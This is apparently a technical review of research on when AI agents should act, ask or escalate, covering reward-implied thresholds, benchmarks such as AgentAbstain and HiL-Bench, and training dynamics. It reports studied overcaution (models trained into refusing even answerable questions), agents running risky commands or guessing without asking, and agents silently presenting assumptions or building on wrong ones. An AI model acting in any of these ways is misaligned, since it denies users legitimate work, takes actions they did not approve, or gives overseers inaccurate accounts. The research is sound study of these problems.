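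A developer measuring an agent's response to costs should keep the temperature fixed, because this setting, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, can affect more than the criterion. Cacioli tested three small models on factual questions at seven temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion steadily from about −2.9 to −1.4, but measured sensitivity also rose and accuracy fell, in one model from 59% to 34%. Changing the temperature can alter the answer whose correctness is in question, unlike changing a radiologist's pay, which doesn't alter the mammogram.

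### Agents with tools

The small models in FLIPACT were mostly reluctant to act, but the tool-using agents in *AgentAbstain* (July 2026) mostly leaned toward acting. All 17 agents had a positive c, which here means reluctance to stop, and for 15 of them the 95% interval was entirely above zero. The format may explain much of the contrast, since models in FLIPACT judge somebody else's plan, while agents in *AgentAbstain* are told to complete a task.

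Whether these agents under-ask depends on what they should expect. Applied in reverse, the formula for the best criterion turns each agent's figures into the probability threshold it was in effect using:

| Agent | d' | c | Threshold if half of tasks call for stopping | Threshold if one in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | 0.56 | 76% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 | 70% | 20% |
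| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | 0.01 | 50% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | 0.85 | 78% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 | 0.76 | 73% | 23% |

Agents should have stopped on half of the benchmark's tasks, so a threshold of 78% can't be justified there unless a needless question is worse than a mistaken action. But nobody told the agents the proportion. Most requests in ordinary use are fine, and an agent that expected trouble one time in ten would have a threshold of 28%. That is reasonable if a mistake is three or four times as bad as a question, but still far too high for a large bank transfer.

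Some evidence suggests that the agents didn't consider how much harm a mistake would do. When stopping was right, they refused or asked in 63% of runs on tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 62% of runs on tasks that only called for a report. An agent that weighed consequences should have shown a bigger difference, though the comparison is rough because a wrong report can also be harmful.

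Newer models are not reliably better at stopping. DeepSeek's sensitivity barely changed from V3.2 to V4 Pro, while its criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76. Liu and colleagues say training that rewards action would produce this pattern. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The software around the model also matters. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly stopped on 79% of tasks in Anthropic's own agent software and on 92% in OpenClaw, an alternative. It also finished fewer of the sound tasks in OpenClaw (70%, compared with 76%). The service hosting the model changed too, so the software may not explain all of the difference. Either way, the threshold needs to be measured for the whole system as people will use it.

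### Implicit thresholds and stated costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed some of this guesswork by telling models how likely they were to be right. Eight models predicted decisions that people had already made: whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Most prompts included an accuracy signal, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model then chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate to a human.

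A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. The e/m rule puts the right threshold at 1 − e/m, so each implicit threshold corresponds to a cost ratio m/e, the cost of an error measured in escalations:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
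| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

None of these prompts mentioned costs, so no row is right or wrong by itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would unintentionally start treating errors as about a fifth as serious. Model size again did not predict the threshold.

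The figures over 100% come from extending a straight line beyond the data. They suggest the two models would escalate more than half the time even when certain to be right, but the exact values mean little. The models always wrote 1 to escalate and 0 to implement, so a preference for one digit could explain some of the differences.

Without the accuracy signal, models have to rely on their own estimates of their accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred these estimates from how often each model escalated without the signal, and found that two-thirds were too high. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but for particular groups of cases they were up to 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

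DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that implementing a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75%. They supplied the accuracy signal throughout, and the table shows how often each model made the better choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No stated cost, little or no reasoning | 62% | 65% |
| Stated cost only | 64% | 76% |
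| More reasoning only | 62% | 73% |
| Stated cost and more reasoning | 79% | 87% |

Qwen3.5-9B needed both. Reasoning alone improved its predictions but made it escalate less. GPT-5-mini benefited from either one, perhaps because its lowest setting still allows a little reasoning. The test used only one cost ratio, so it can't show whether the models would adjust correctly to a ratio of 40.

Fine-tuning worked best. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on written calculations that took the accuracy from the signal, converted it to an error rate, multiplied that by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1, using six cost ratios from 2 to 50. The model then chose nearly perfectly, including on the film task, which was not in its training data.

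This result is less impressive than it sounds, because when the prompt states the accuracy, one line of ordinary code can make the same choice without error. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed that number, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did correct arithmetic with it. It was still right about 84% of the time overall, since at a ratio of 50 almost any estimate leads to escalation. At a ratio of 4, where the estimate matters, it was right only 48–68% of the time. The training had taught the model to use a probability but not to estimate one, which a server agent reading a ticket would have to do itself.

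### Stated thresholds

A group led by Adam Kalai proposed putting the threshold in the prompt. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns t, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether small open models do this on short factual questions. The main experiment, published in November 2026, covered 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

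At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. That increase does not show that the models had begun to respect the threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

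The models already abstained on 93% of questions at the 50% threshold, so they had little room to abstain more. But Moon also tested models with plenty of room, including four that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions, and their abstention rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold shouldn't answer it at 90%, unless the stated threshold changes its belief about the answer. Without the added line, the 12 versions were inconsistent in this way on 13.5% of questions on average, and one was on 40%.

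In Moon's next test, the prompt showed a model its own earlier answer, a percentage chance that the answer was correct, and the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models did better, Qwen3-14B with 0.46 and Phi-4 with 0.31, but their abstention rates still hardly changed with the threshold when they had to judge their own answers. A model that can compare two numbers when asked evidently won't necessarily do so unprompted.

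Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model, OLMo 3 7B, on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 30%, a threshold missing from its training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50% threshold. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions at stricter thresholds, but adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised its answer rate at the 75% threshold from 5% to 93%.

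Applying the threshold outside the model is more dependable. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, converted its response to a probability using questions with known answers, and had a program decide whether to answer. As the threshold rose from 50% to 75% to 90%, the share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% to 4%. The conversion is the weak point. When Moon fitted it on one set of questions and applied it to a harder set, the program answered too many questions, and at the 75% threshold it scored worse than never answering.

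Larger models may well comply better. Moon reports that Kalai's group found that four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four would still have scored higher by abstaining every time. In other work that Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when it needed only a 10% chance of being right to justify answering. All of these results concern abstention, where the model only has to judge its own answer, and none of the studies involved stating a threshold to an agent that could do damage.

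### Telling agents when to ask

Most developers write instructions such as "ask if anything important is unclear" without giving a number. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested how well such instructions work for data-science agents that may lack information. In 51 pairs of tasks, the original version names the column of data to predict, while the altered version leaves two equally plausible choices. In another 61 pairs, the altered version omits how the predictions will be scored.

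When nobody invited them to ask questions, five agents built a model for the wrong column in 39–63% of the ambiguous tasks. At most 4% of any agent's final answers presented the choice of column as an assumption that the user could correct. Yet some agents had noticed the ambiguity. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly mentioned it in its working in 64% of runs.

Stoisser and colleagues then let agents ask one question before starting work and compared a permissive instruction with a conservative one. With the permissive instruction, agents asked about most of the ambiguous tasks but also about many of the clear ones. On the clear versions of the column tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions were about style.

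The conservative instruction reduced needless questions, but its effect on useful ones varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about roughly 94% of the tasks with an ambiguous column and none of the clear ones, which implies a d' of almost 4. When the scoring method was missing, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about only 5% of tasks and GPT-5.4 about almost none, and both otherwise guessed without saying so.

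Every combination of agent and instruction did poorly on at least one of the two sets. Stoisser and colleagues conclude that the agents lack a reliable way to detect that something is missing. That seems right for the scoring method, because agents hardly ever mentioned in their working that it was missing. It is less convincing for the columns, where several agents noticed the gap and carried on. An agent that never asks gives no information about its d', because any level of sensitivity is compatible with zero hits and zero false alarms. A third instruction, between the other two, would have helped tell the explanations apart.

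### Stated base rates

Models respond much more strongly to stated prevalence than Moon's models did to stated thresholds. Laubrock had six open models judge whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%. For an ideal observer, this increase adds ln 16, or 2.77, to the log odds that any text is AI-written.

Each model had a base version, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, which its developers had turned into an assistant. The base models shifted by 6–51% of the ideal amount. Five of the six post-trained models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount, and the sixth, OLMo 3 Think, shifted by less than half of it.

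Most of the change was in the criterion, which moved reliably in all 14 comparisons where the model's answers varied enough to measure it properly. d' changed reliably in only three of those. The size of the overshoot is less certain. When Laubrock mentioned the share of human texts first, the shift in Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.7 to 5.6. The post-trained models also gave more extreme log odds in general, so part of the overshoot may reflect exaggerated confidence rather than special attention to the base rate.

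People in the dot experiment also responded more to prevalence than to payoffs, but they adjusted too little to both. The models seem to have a more extreme version of the same imbalance, though the comparison is loose because Moon and Laubrock used different tasks and mostly different models. A fairer test would change the odds and the cost ratio equally for the same agent, which should shift its criterion by the same amount in each case.

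The overshoot did little harm in Laubrock's task because most of the models could barely tell the two kinds of text apart, and an observer with no useful evidence should always give the more common answer anyway. The same overshoot would matter more in an agent that is good at recognising risk. Suppose misses and false alarms are equally bad, and a developer correctly tells an agent with a d' of 2 that 20% of commands are risky. The best criterion is about 0.7, which catches 62% of the risky commands. An agent that gives the base rate twice its proper weight would have a criterion of about 1.4 and catch only 35%.

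## Writing a reward that asks for a given threshold

Telling a model the severity of its mistakes often changes its threshold very little. A developer can instead train the agent with rewards for the four outcomes. Any four rewards imply a probability threshold, even if the developer didn't intend one, so the developer can also start with the desired threshold and calculate rewards that produce it.

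### From four rewards to a threshold

Suppose the server agent is considering a command that is risky with probability p. Escalating earns more on average than running the command when

p > G / (G + S)

G is what the agent gives up by escalating a harmless command, which is the reward for a correct pass minus the reward for a needless escalation. S is what it saves by escalating a risky command, which is the reward for a hit minus the reward for a miss.

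If the reward is +1 for a right action, 0 for escalating, and −λ for a wrong action, where λ is the error penalty, then G is 1 and S is λ, so the threshold is 1/(1 + λ).

To work backwards from a threshold t, the developer makes S exactly (1 − t)/t times as large as G. A 1% threshold needs a ratio of 99, so λ = 99, and a 0.1% threshold needs λ = 999. Other rewards can produce the same threshold. Each row here implies 1%:

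| Correct pass | Needless escalation | Hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 | −99 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −100 |
| +1 | 0 | +50 | −49 |

The second row penalizes the agent by e = 1 for each escalation and m = 100 for each miss. Adding the same amount to both rewards for risky commands, or multiplying all four rewards by the same positive number, does not change the threshold.

Any other reward that depends on the agent's choice also affects the threshold. If the developer adds a bonus of 1 for finishing without interrupting anyone, the threshold in the first row doubles to 2%.

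### What a reward for success alone teaches

Many tests of AI systems give 1 for a right answer or a completed task and 0 for anything else. If escalating ends the task with a score of 0, then λ = 0 and the agent should never escalate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that under this grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, where models fix bugs in real software and are graded only on whether the fix passes the tests.

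The opposite is true if somebody answers the agent's question and the task continues. Asking then carries no penalty and may help, so the agent should ask whenever the answer has any chance of being useful. The same reward can therefore produce an agent that never asks or one that asks about everything, depending on what happens after a question. In both cases, the agent scores no lower for wiping a database than for leaving a ticket unfinished.

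### Training with different penalties

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested abstention in models trained with the +1, 0 and −λ rewards, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained six copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, using a different penalty for each copy.

The copy with no penalty almost always answered and was wrong about 15% of the time. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the copies abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. At λ = 20 the model stopped answering altogether, which the payoffs alone don't explain.

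A larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed a smoother trade-off on hard math problems. The last three columns show its results under different penalties, in points per problem.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 0.89 | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
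| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Each of these three models scores best at the penalty it trained on. Compared with the λ = 1 model, the λ = 10 model gave up about seven right answers for every wrong one it avoided. That trade raises the score when a wrong answer loses ten points but lowers it when a wrong answer loses one.

These results show that a higher penalty makes a model more cautious, but they don't show that each model reached the threshold its reward implied. On the logic puzzles, the λ = 1 model should have answered whenever it was more than 50% likely to be right. It abstained on 19.5% of them. When Mohamadi and colleagues retested it on the puzzles it had abstained on, with up to 64 attempts in all, it eventually answered nearly all of them and got about four in five right. The model may therefore have been too cautious at first, although it could also have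 reasoned better on some of the later attempts.

The training method also matters. Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the responses in a group earn only two different rewards, that division cancels out the size of the gap between the rewards, so the size of the penalty has no effect.

### One model for every penalty

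Training a separate agent for each penalty is inconvenient, since the server agent needs different thresholds for different commands. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on penalties drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and stated the penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

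They suspect that training treated the changing penalty largely as noise. A model that ignores the stated penalty does best by using the threshold for the average penalty, which was 3.6 here. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the model that was given the changing penalty.

For the server agent, this kind of averaging could be dangerous. If half of its training commands carried a penalty of 9 and half a penalty of 999, an agent that learned only the average would escalate at a risk of about 0.2%. It would escalate far too often in the first group, where the right threshold is 10%, and not often enough in the second, where it is 0.1%.

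A developer can also keep the separate models and use them in sequence. On the mathematics problems, Mohamadi and colleagues started with the λ = 10 model and passed each problem it declined to the next most cautious one. The sequence got 90% right with an average of 1.6 queries per problem, close to the 91% from a majority vote over 16 answers. This method escalates each declined problem to a less cautious model rather than a more reliable one, and the last model almost always answers. Leaving out the last model reduced wrong answers from 10% to 7%.

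Kalai and colleagues want each test question to include the penalty for a wrong answer. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" would earn 0. (They print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) The scoring in Moon's tests implies the same threshold.

They argue for stating the penalty because, when it is hidden, no single imperfect model can be best for every penalty, and developers have to guess which trade-off to make. If the penalty is stated, one model could adjust to it and be best for all of them. They would add these penalties to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench instead of creating more hallucination tests, because a model that guesses would still win on established benchmarks without penalties. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai,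 Nachum and colleagues, 2026) also makes this proposal and calls such tests "open rubric" evaluations.

Reinforced Hesitation suggests that a model of this kind is hard to train. Mohamadi and colleagues also tested 11 frontier models from 2025 with stated penalties of up to 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. Open-rubric tests would expose this failure and give developers a reason to fix it.

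### Pricing a robot's questions

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, trained a simulated household robot to decide when to ask a question before helping someone. The robot watches a simulated person, guesses what the person intends and what help they need, and can ask about either. He and colleagues used these rewards, where c is the cost of asking:

| | Robot asks | Robot acts without asking |
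|---|---|---|
| **Question was needed** | 1 − c | −1 |
| **Question was not needed** | −c | +1 |

Here G is 1 + c and S is 2 − c, so the robot should ask when the probability that a question is needed exceeds (1 + c)/3. This threshold is 40% if c is 0.2 and 50% if c is 0.5.

He and colleagues worried about robots that act while still unsure and about robots that get better results mainly by pestering people. They wanted the reward to penalise missed questions strongly and needless ones mildly. At c = 0.2 the penalties are −1 and −0.2. But a robot that asks a needless question also misses the point it would have earned for acting correctly, so the losses are 1.8 for a missed question and 1.2 for a needless one, which are much closer than the penalties.

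Even if asking carries no penalty, the threshold is a third. That may suit a robot that might fetch the wrong cup, but it is far too high for the server agent. Lowering the threshold to 1% with c = 0.2 would require raising the penalty for a missed question from 1 to 118. The robot also has a daily limit on questions, so its threshold should be even higher when it might run out.

For comparison, He and colleagues trained another version on a loss with one penalty for asking and another for an error made without asking. The model minimizes this loss by asking when the probability of error exceeds the ratio of the asking penalty to the error penalty, which is the e/m rule. When they use the model, however, they compare that ratio with its probability of choosing "ask" rather than with the probability of error, so a low ratio could make a partly trained model ask more often than the penalties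 justify.

Both trained versions were highly accurate and asked fewer questions than the versions that asked most. They often asked less as they learned about the person. A fixed threshold should have this effect, because questions become less necessary.

He and colleagues scored the robots by dividing accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step, which implies a threshold for asking. A robot that is right 80% of the time and asks one question every four steps scores 0.64. Asking one more question raises that score only if it improves the chance of being right by more than 64 percentage points. This threshold rises with the robot's score, even though people's time has not become more valuable.

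Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed a reward for AgentAsk, a module that checks messages passed between AI agents and can ask for clarification. They wanted to stop small errors from spreading between agents while limiting delay and expense. A question scores 1 if it settles the matter and -1 if another is needed, while staying silent scores 0. On their own, these rewards favour asking when the chance of settling the matter is above 50%. A further penalty discourages frequent questions. Only a separate reward for the final result penalises the module for letting a faulty message through.

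### HiL-Bench

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask for information they need. Its 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks each have three to five information gaps planted in them. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing details, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, one database question asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick a stop must be.

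Agents mostly have to discover the gaps as they work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 63% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could inspect the databases, and 11% when it could only read the tasks. The agent asks questions through a tool in which another language model plays the human. The tool provides the missing information if the question targets a planted gap. Otherwise it replies only "irrelevant question", so a sensible question about anything else counts as a mistake.

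Ask-F1 combines precision (the share of questions that target a gap) with recall (the share of gaps the agent asks about). Elfeki and colleagues chose it to stop agents from scoring well by asking about everything. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 0.15.

This table shows results for leading models of spring 2026. Success means completing the task in at least one of three attempts. The first figure is for agents that received all the information at the start, and the second is for agents that had to ask.

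| Model | Database success | Database Ask-F1 | Software success | Software Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% → 5% | 0.19 | 72% → 3% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% → 17% | 0.29 | 64% → 2% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% → 34% | 0.53 | 88% → 7% | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% → 38% | 0.62 | 69% → 12% | 0.28 |

Part of the drop comes from the design, because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 62% chance of finding each of four gaps will find all four in only 15% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it will find all four at least once on 38% of tasks. The 38% figure happens to match Claude's database score. Ask-F1 also does not always track success, since Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 on software tasks but the highest success rate.

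Elfeki and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures and found a different pattern in each model family:

- The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and built confidently on wrong assumptions. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a database column after reading that it did not exist.
- Claude often noticed a problem but submitted an answer anyway.
- Gemini asked many broad questions on database tasks, averaging 6.6 per task compared with 1.0 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

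The evidence for Claude's pattern is limited by small samples. Elfeki and colleagues report that Claude recognised it was stuck in 45% of one class of failures, but that class contained only 20 database failures, from runs in which it could not ask questions. When it had the question tool, it recognised it was stuck in 40% of another 20.

Newer models do much better. In late 2026, the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder at 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59%, apparently for success within three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 is at 38% on the same list but averaged 25% across the two kinds of task in the original results, so the old and new figures are not directly comparable. The improvement within the list is still large. But a model can reach a high success rate by asking many questions, so these scores don't show how often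 the models interrupt people needlessly.

Instructions can also change the results greatly. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents on HiL-Bench tasks. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 7% of the tasks with its default instructions and 53% when told it must ask, while its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. The paper's best instructions for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 raised its score only from 3% to 15%.

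### Training a model to ask

Elfeki and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. Ask-F1 is hard to train on directly because it gives only one score at the end of a task, so they scored each question separately. A question that targets a gap earns 0.3, and one that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved point loses 0.1. They made the reward larger than the penalty to encourage the model to try asking. With these rewards alone, a question has a positive expected reward when its chance of targeting a gap is above 25%.

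At the end of the task, the model also receives a bonus equal to the share of gaps it found. In a task with four gaps, each one adds 0.25, so a successful question is worth 0.55 and the threshold falls to about 15%. The threshold is about 14% with three gaps and 17% with five. Elfeki and colleagues withhold this bonus when the model finds no gaps, which they say prevents the model from learning to stay silent. The bonus would be zero in that case anyway, so the incentive to ask comes from the rewards themselves.

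The reward and the benchmark score can rank agents differently. The agent that finds four of five gaps with 50 questions would get a reward of −2.6 in training, compared with 0 for staying silent, but its Ask-F1 is higher than a silent agent's. Ask-F1 also has no fixed threshold for asking. If each relevant question finds a new gap, another question raises the expected score when its chance of success is more than half the current Ask-F1. The threshold is therefore 10% for an agent scoring 0.2 and 30% for one scoring 0.6.

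The model trained on 120 tasks of one kind and was then tested on 30 new tasks of each kind. Both precision and recall improved. A blog post by the same team, *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. Task success also rose, although the reward gave no credit for completing the task. Training on one kind of task also improved Ask-F1 on the other, but by less.

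Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve. The rise in precision suggests that it learned more than to ask more often. However, the same answering tool judged the questions in both kinds of task, so the model may have partly learned to phrase questions the tool accepts. Every task also contained gaps, so the model never trained on one where it should ask nothing. Testing it on the original, fully specified tasks would show whether it learned when to ask or just assumes that something is always missing.

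## Why training can miss the threshold the reward asks for

A model that learns by small updates can end up far from the threshold a rational agent would calculate from the same rewards. Che and colleagues showed in August 2026 that a model can drift into abstaining on everything, including questions it answers well, and that GRPO's arithmetic can change the penalty the developer set. Their evidence, like nearly all the evidence below, comes from models that answer or decline factual questions.

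### How a model comes to refuse everything

Che and colleagues represent the decision to answer as a gate. For each question, the model has a number v and answers with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−v). Training raises or lowers v. In their analysis, the model collapses into abstention only if three conditions all hold at once.

First, answering everything loses points on average. With an error penalty of λ = 4.5, the model should answer when it is more than 82% likely to be right. Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard and the model gets a quarter of them right, while the rest are easy and it gets 95% right. An answer to a hard question then loses 3.1 points on average and an answer to an easy one gains 0.7, so answering everything loses about 2.4 points per question.

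The second condition is that the questions share part of the gate. If each question had its own v, training would lower v on the hard questions and raise it on the easy ones, and the model would end close to the right threshold. But a network uses the same weights for every question, so part of v is a bias common to all of them. In the example, the hard questions push that bias down about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones push it up, so the bias falls and lowers v on the easy questions too. The model could offset this by relying more on the signal that a question is easy, but in the analysis that signal is bounded and takes much longer to grow.

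The third condition is that abstaining is an action the model samples during training. A model that rarely answers rarely receives the reward for a correct answer. The reward's push on v equals p(1 − p) times the average gain from answering, where p is the probability of answering. The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 when p is 50% to about 0.001 when p is one in a thousand, which makes the push about 250 times weaker. On an easy question, the push is still towards answering, but it is too weak to matter.

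Developers usually guard against this kind of drift by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from the original model's. Its pull on the gate value v back towards the original value v₀ is β × p(1 − p) × (v₀ − v). The reward signal also contains the factor p(1 − p), so the two fade together. The pull fades because the divergence averages over the responses the model now gives, and responses it has stopped giving hardly count.

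The safeguard is also weak. For a model that originally answered 88% of the time, abstaining every time gives a divergence of only about 2.1. With β = 0.01, that takes 0.02 points off the reward, while abstaining saves about two points per question. Measuring the divergence in the other direction would maintain the pull toward the model's original behavior, but standard training doesn't do that.

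Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from well below zero towards zero, quickly at first and then more slowly, so the model seems to be improving to someone watching only that curve. The model can eventually recover because its response to easy questions keeps growing slowly, but the analysis predicts that recovery may take an extremely long time.

### The collapse in trained models

Che and colleagues then produced the collapse in real language models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B three times on short factual questions, with the example's 80/20 mix. The model's first token had to be one of two, one meaning "answer" and the other "refuse", so they could read the probability of answering directly. They tracked it on 500 easy questions kept out of training.

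They also ran a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left the rest of the training unchanged, including the KL penalty on those questions. The table gives the median answer probability on the easy questions.

| Run | Before training | After 10 steps | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model | 1.000 | 0.008 or less | 0.00002 or less |
| 1.5B control | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
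| 7B model | 0.555 | near zero | 1.0 |
| 7B control | 0.555 | 0.930 | 1.000 |

When the experimenters forced the 1.5B model to answer, it was right 94–97% of the time throughout, so it had kept the ability to answer. The control shows that the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. By the end, the reward gradient was exactly zero, compared with 108 in the control, and the KL penalty gradient was below 0.000000001.

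The 7B model started out more cautious, declining about half of the questions it could answer. Its answer probability collapsed just as fast, stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps, and recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The recovery was incomplete. On the easy questions, the median answer probability was 1.0 but the average was only 0.65. This was a single run, and a developer with a normal training budget would probably have stopped long before step 6,000.

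These experiments show that the collapse can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. The experimenters chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points. A choice between two fixed tokens is also easier to flip than a habit of writing refusals in free text, and nobody has tested free-text refusals in this way. The mathematical proof doesn't fully cover an ordinary network, where the same weights determine both whether to answer and what the answer is.

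The first condition is easy to meet, though, when the error penalty is large. Acting on every case loses points whenever the share of risky cases exceeds 1/(1 + λ). For the server agent with λ = 99, that share is 1%, and a training set built to teach the agent about risk will contain far more risky commands than that.

### How GRPO can cancel a penalty

The 1.5B and 7B runs used a training method that omits GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Che and colleagues analysed the effect of that division separately. In a group of eight responses to one question, with seven abstentions and one wrong answer that loses 4.5 points, the average score is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49. The wrong answer's normalised score is therefore (−4.5 + 0.56)/1.49 = −2.65. A right answer in its place would have a normalised score of +2.65.

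The two scores are equal in size, and changing the penalty from 1 to 1,000 wouldn't change them. Once the model answers so rarely that a group seldom contains more than one answer, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1. The threshold for answering is then 50% instead of the intended 82%. Che and colleagues confirmed this by enumerating all possible groups and training a small gate with four adjustable numbers on top of a frozen language model. They haven't shown a whole language model moving from one threshold to the other.

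When groups are large and the model answers often, normalisation changes the size of the update but not its direction. On a question the model has a 70% chance of getting right, training therefore pushes the model towards answering when answers are rare and towards abstaining when they are common. The model settles at an answer rate of roughly one over the group size. The number of responses the developer samples, perhaps chosen to fit a computing budget, thus in effect sets the abstention rate on such questions.

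The distortion can be worse for an agent. Several attempts at a factual question may include both right and wrong answers, but a particular command is either risky or harmless, so every attempt that runs it gets the same reward. If all the attempts that act run the same command, then with λ = 99 a group contains only rewards of −99 and 0 for a risky ticket, or +1 and 0 for a harmless one. Normalisation makes the gaps of 99 and 1 equal. However often the agent acts, training then favours running the command whenever fewer than 50% of the tickets that look alike to it are risky, although the reward sets that threshold at 1%.

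Leaving out the division avoids this. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three popular variants of the method and finds that the important difference between them is how they treat the standard deviation. Dividing by it changes what the model is trained to maximise, while subtracting the group's average does not. DAPO, the third variant, discards groups in which all rewards are equal and samples new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this can't prevent the collapse, because the discarded groups contributed nothing and the expected push per sampled response therefore stays the same.

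The division also harms models that state probabilities. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events with and without the division, using rewards that are highest when the stated probability is honest. With the division, the model's probabilities became too extreme, though the outcome it rated most likely was correct about as often as without it. A developer applying a threshold to such probabilities should therefore drop the division too.

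### A reward that works like a switch

If rewards set thresholds, a developer should be able to change how often a model abstains by changing the reward for abstaining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried this in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026). They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on three sets of factual questions. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, while the reward for abstaining ranged from −1 upwards.

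At −1, abstaining is as bad as being wrong, and the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9 the number of answers fell abruptly. A rational model would hardly have changed, because with that reward it should abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%. Raising the reward further had little effect, as the share of questions answered shows:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA |
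|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 52% | 19% | 74% |
| 0 | 50% | 51% | 20% | 73% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 47% | 23% | 73% |

On PopQA the model even answered slightly more questions when abstaining paid better.

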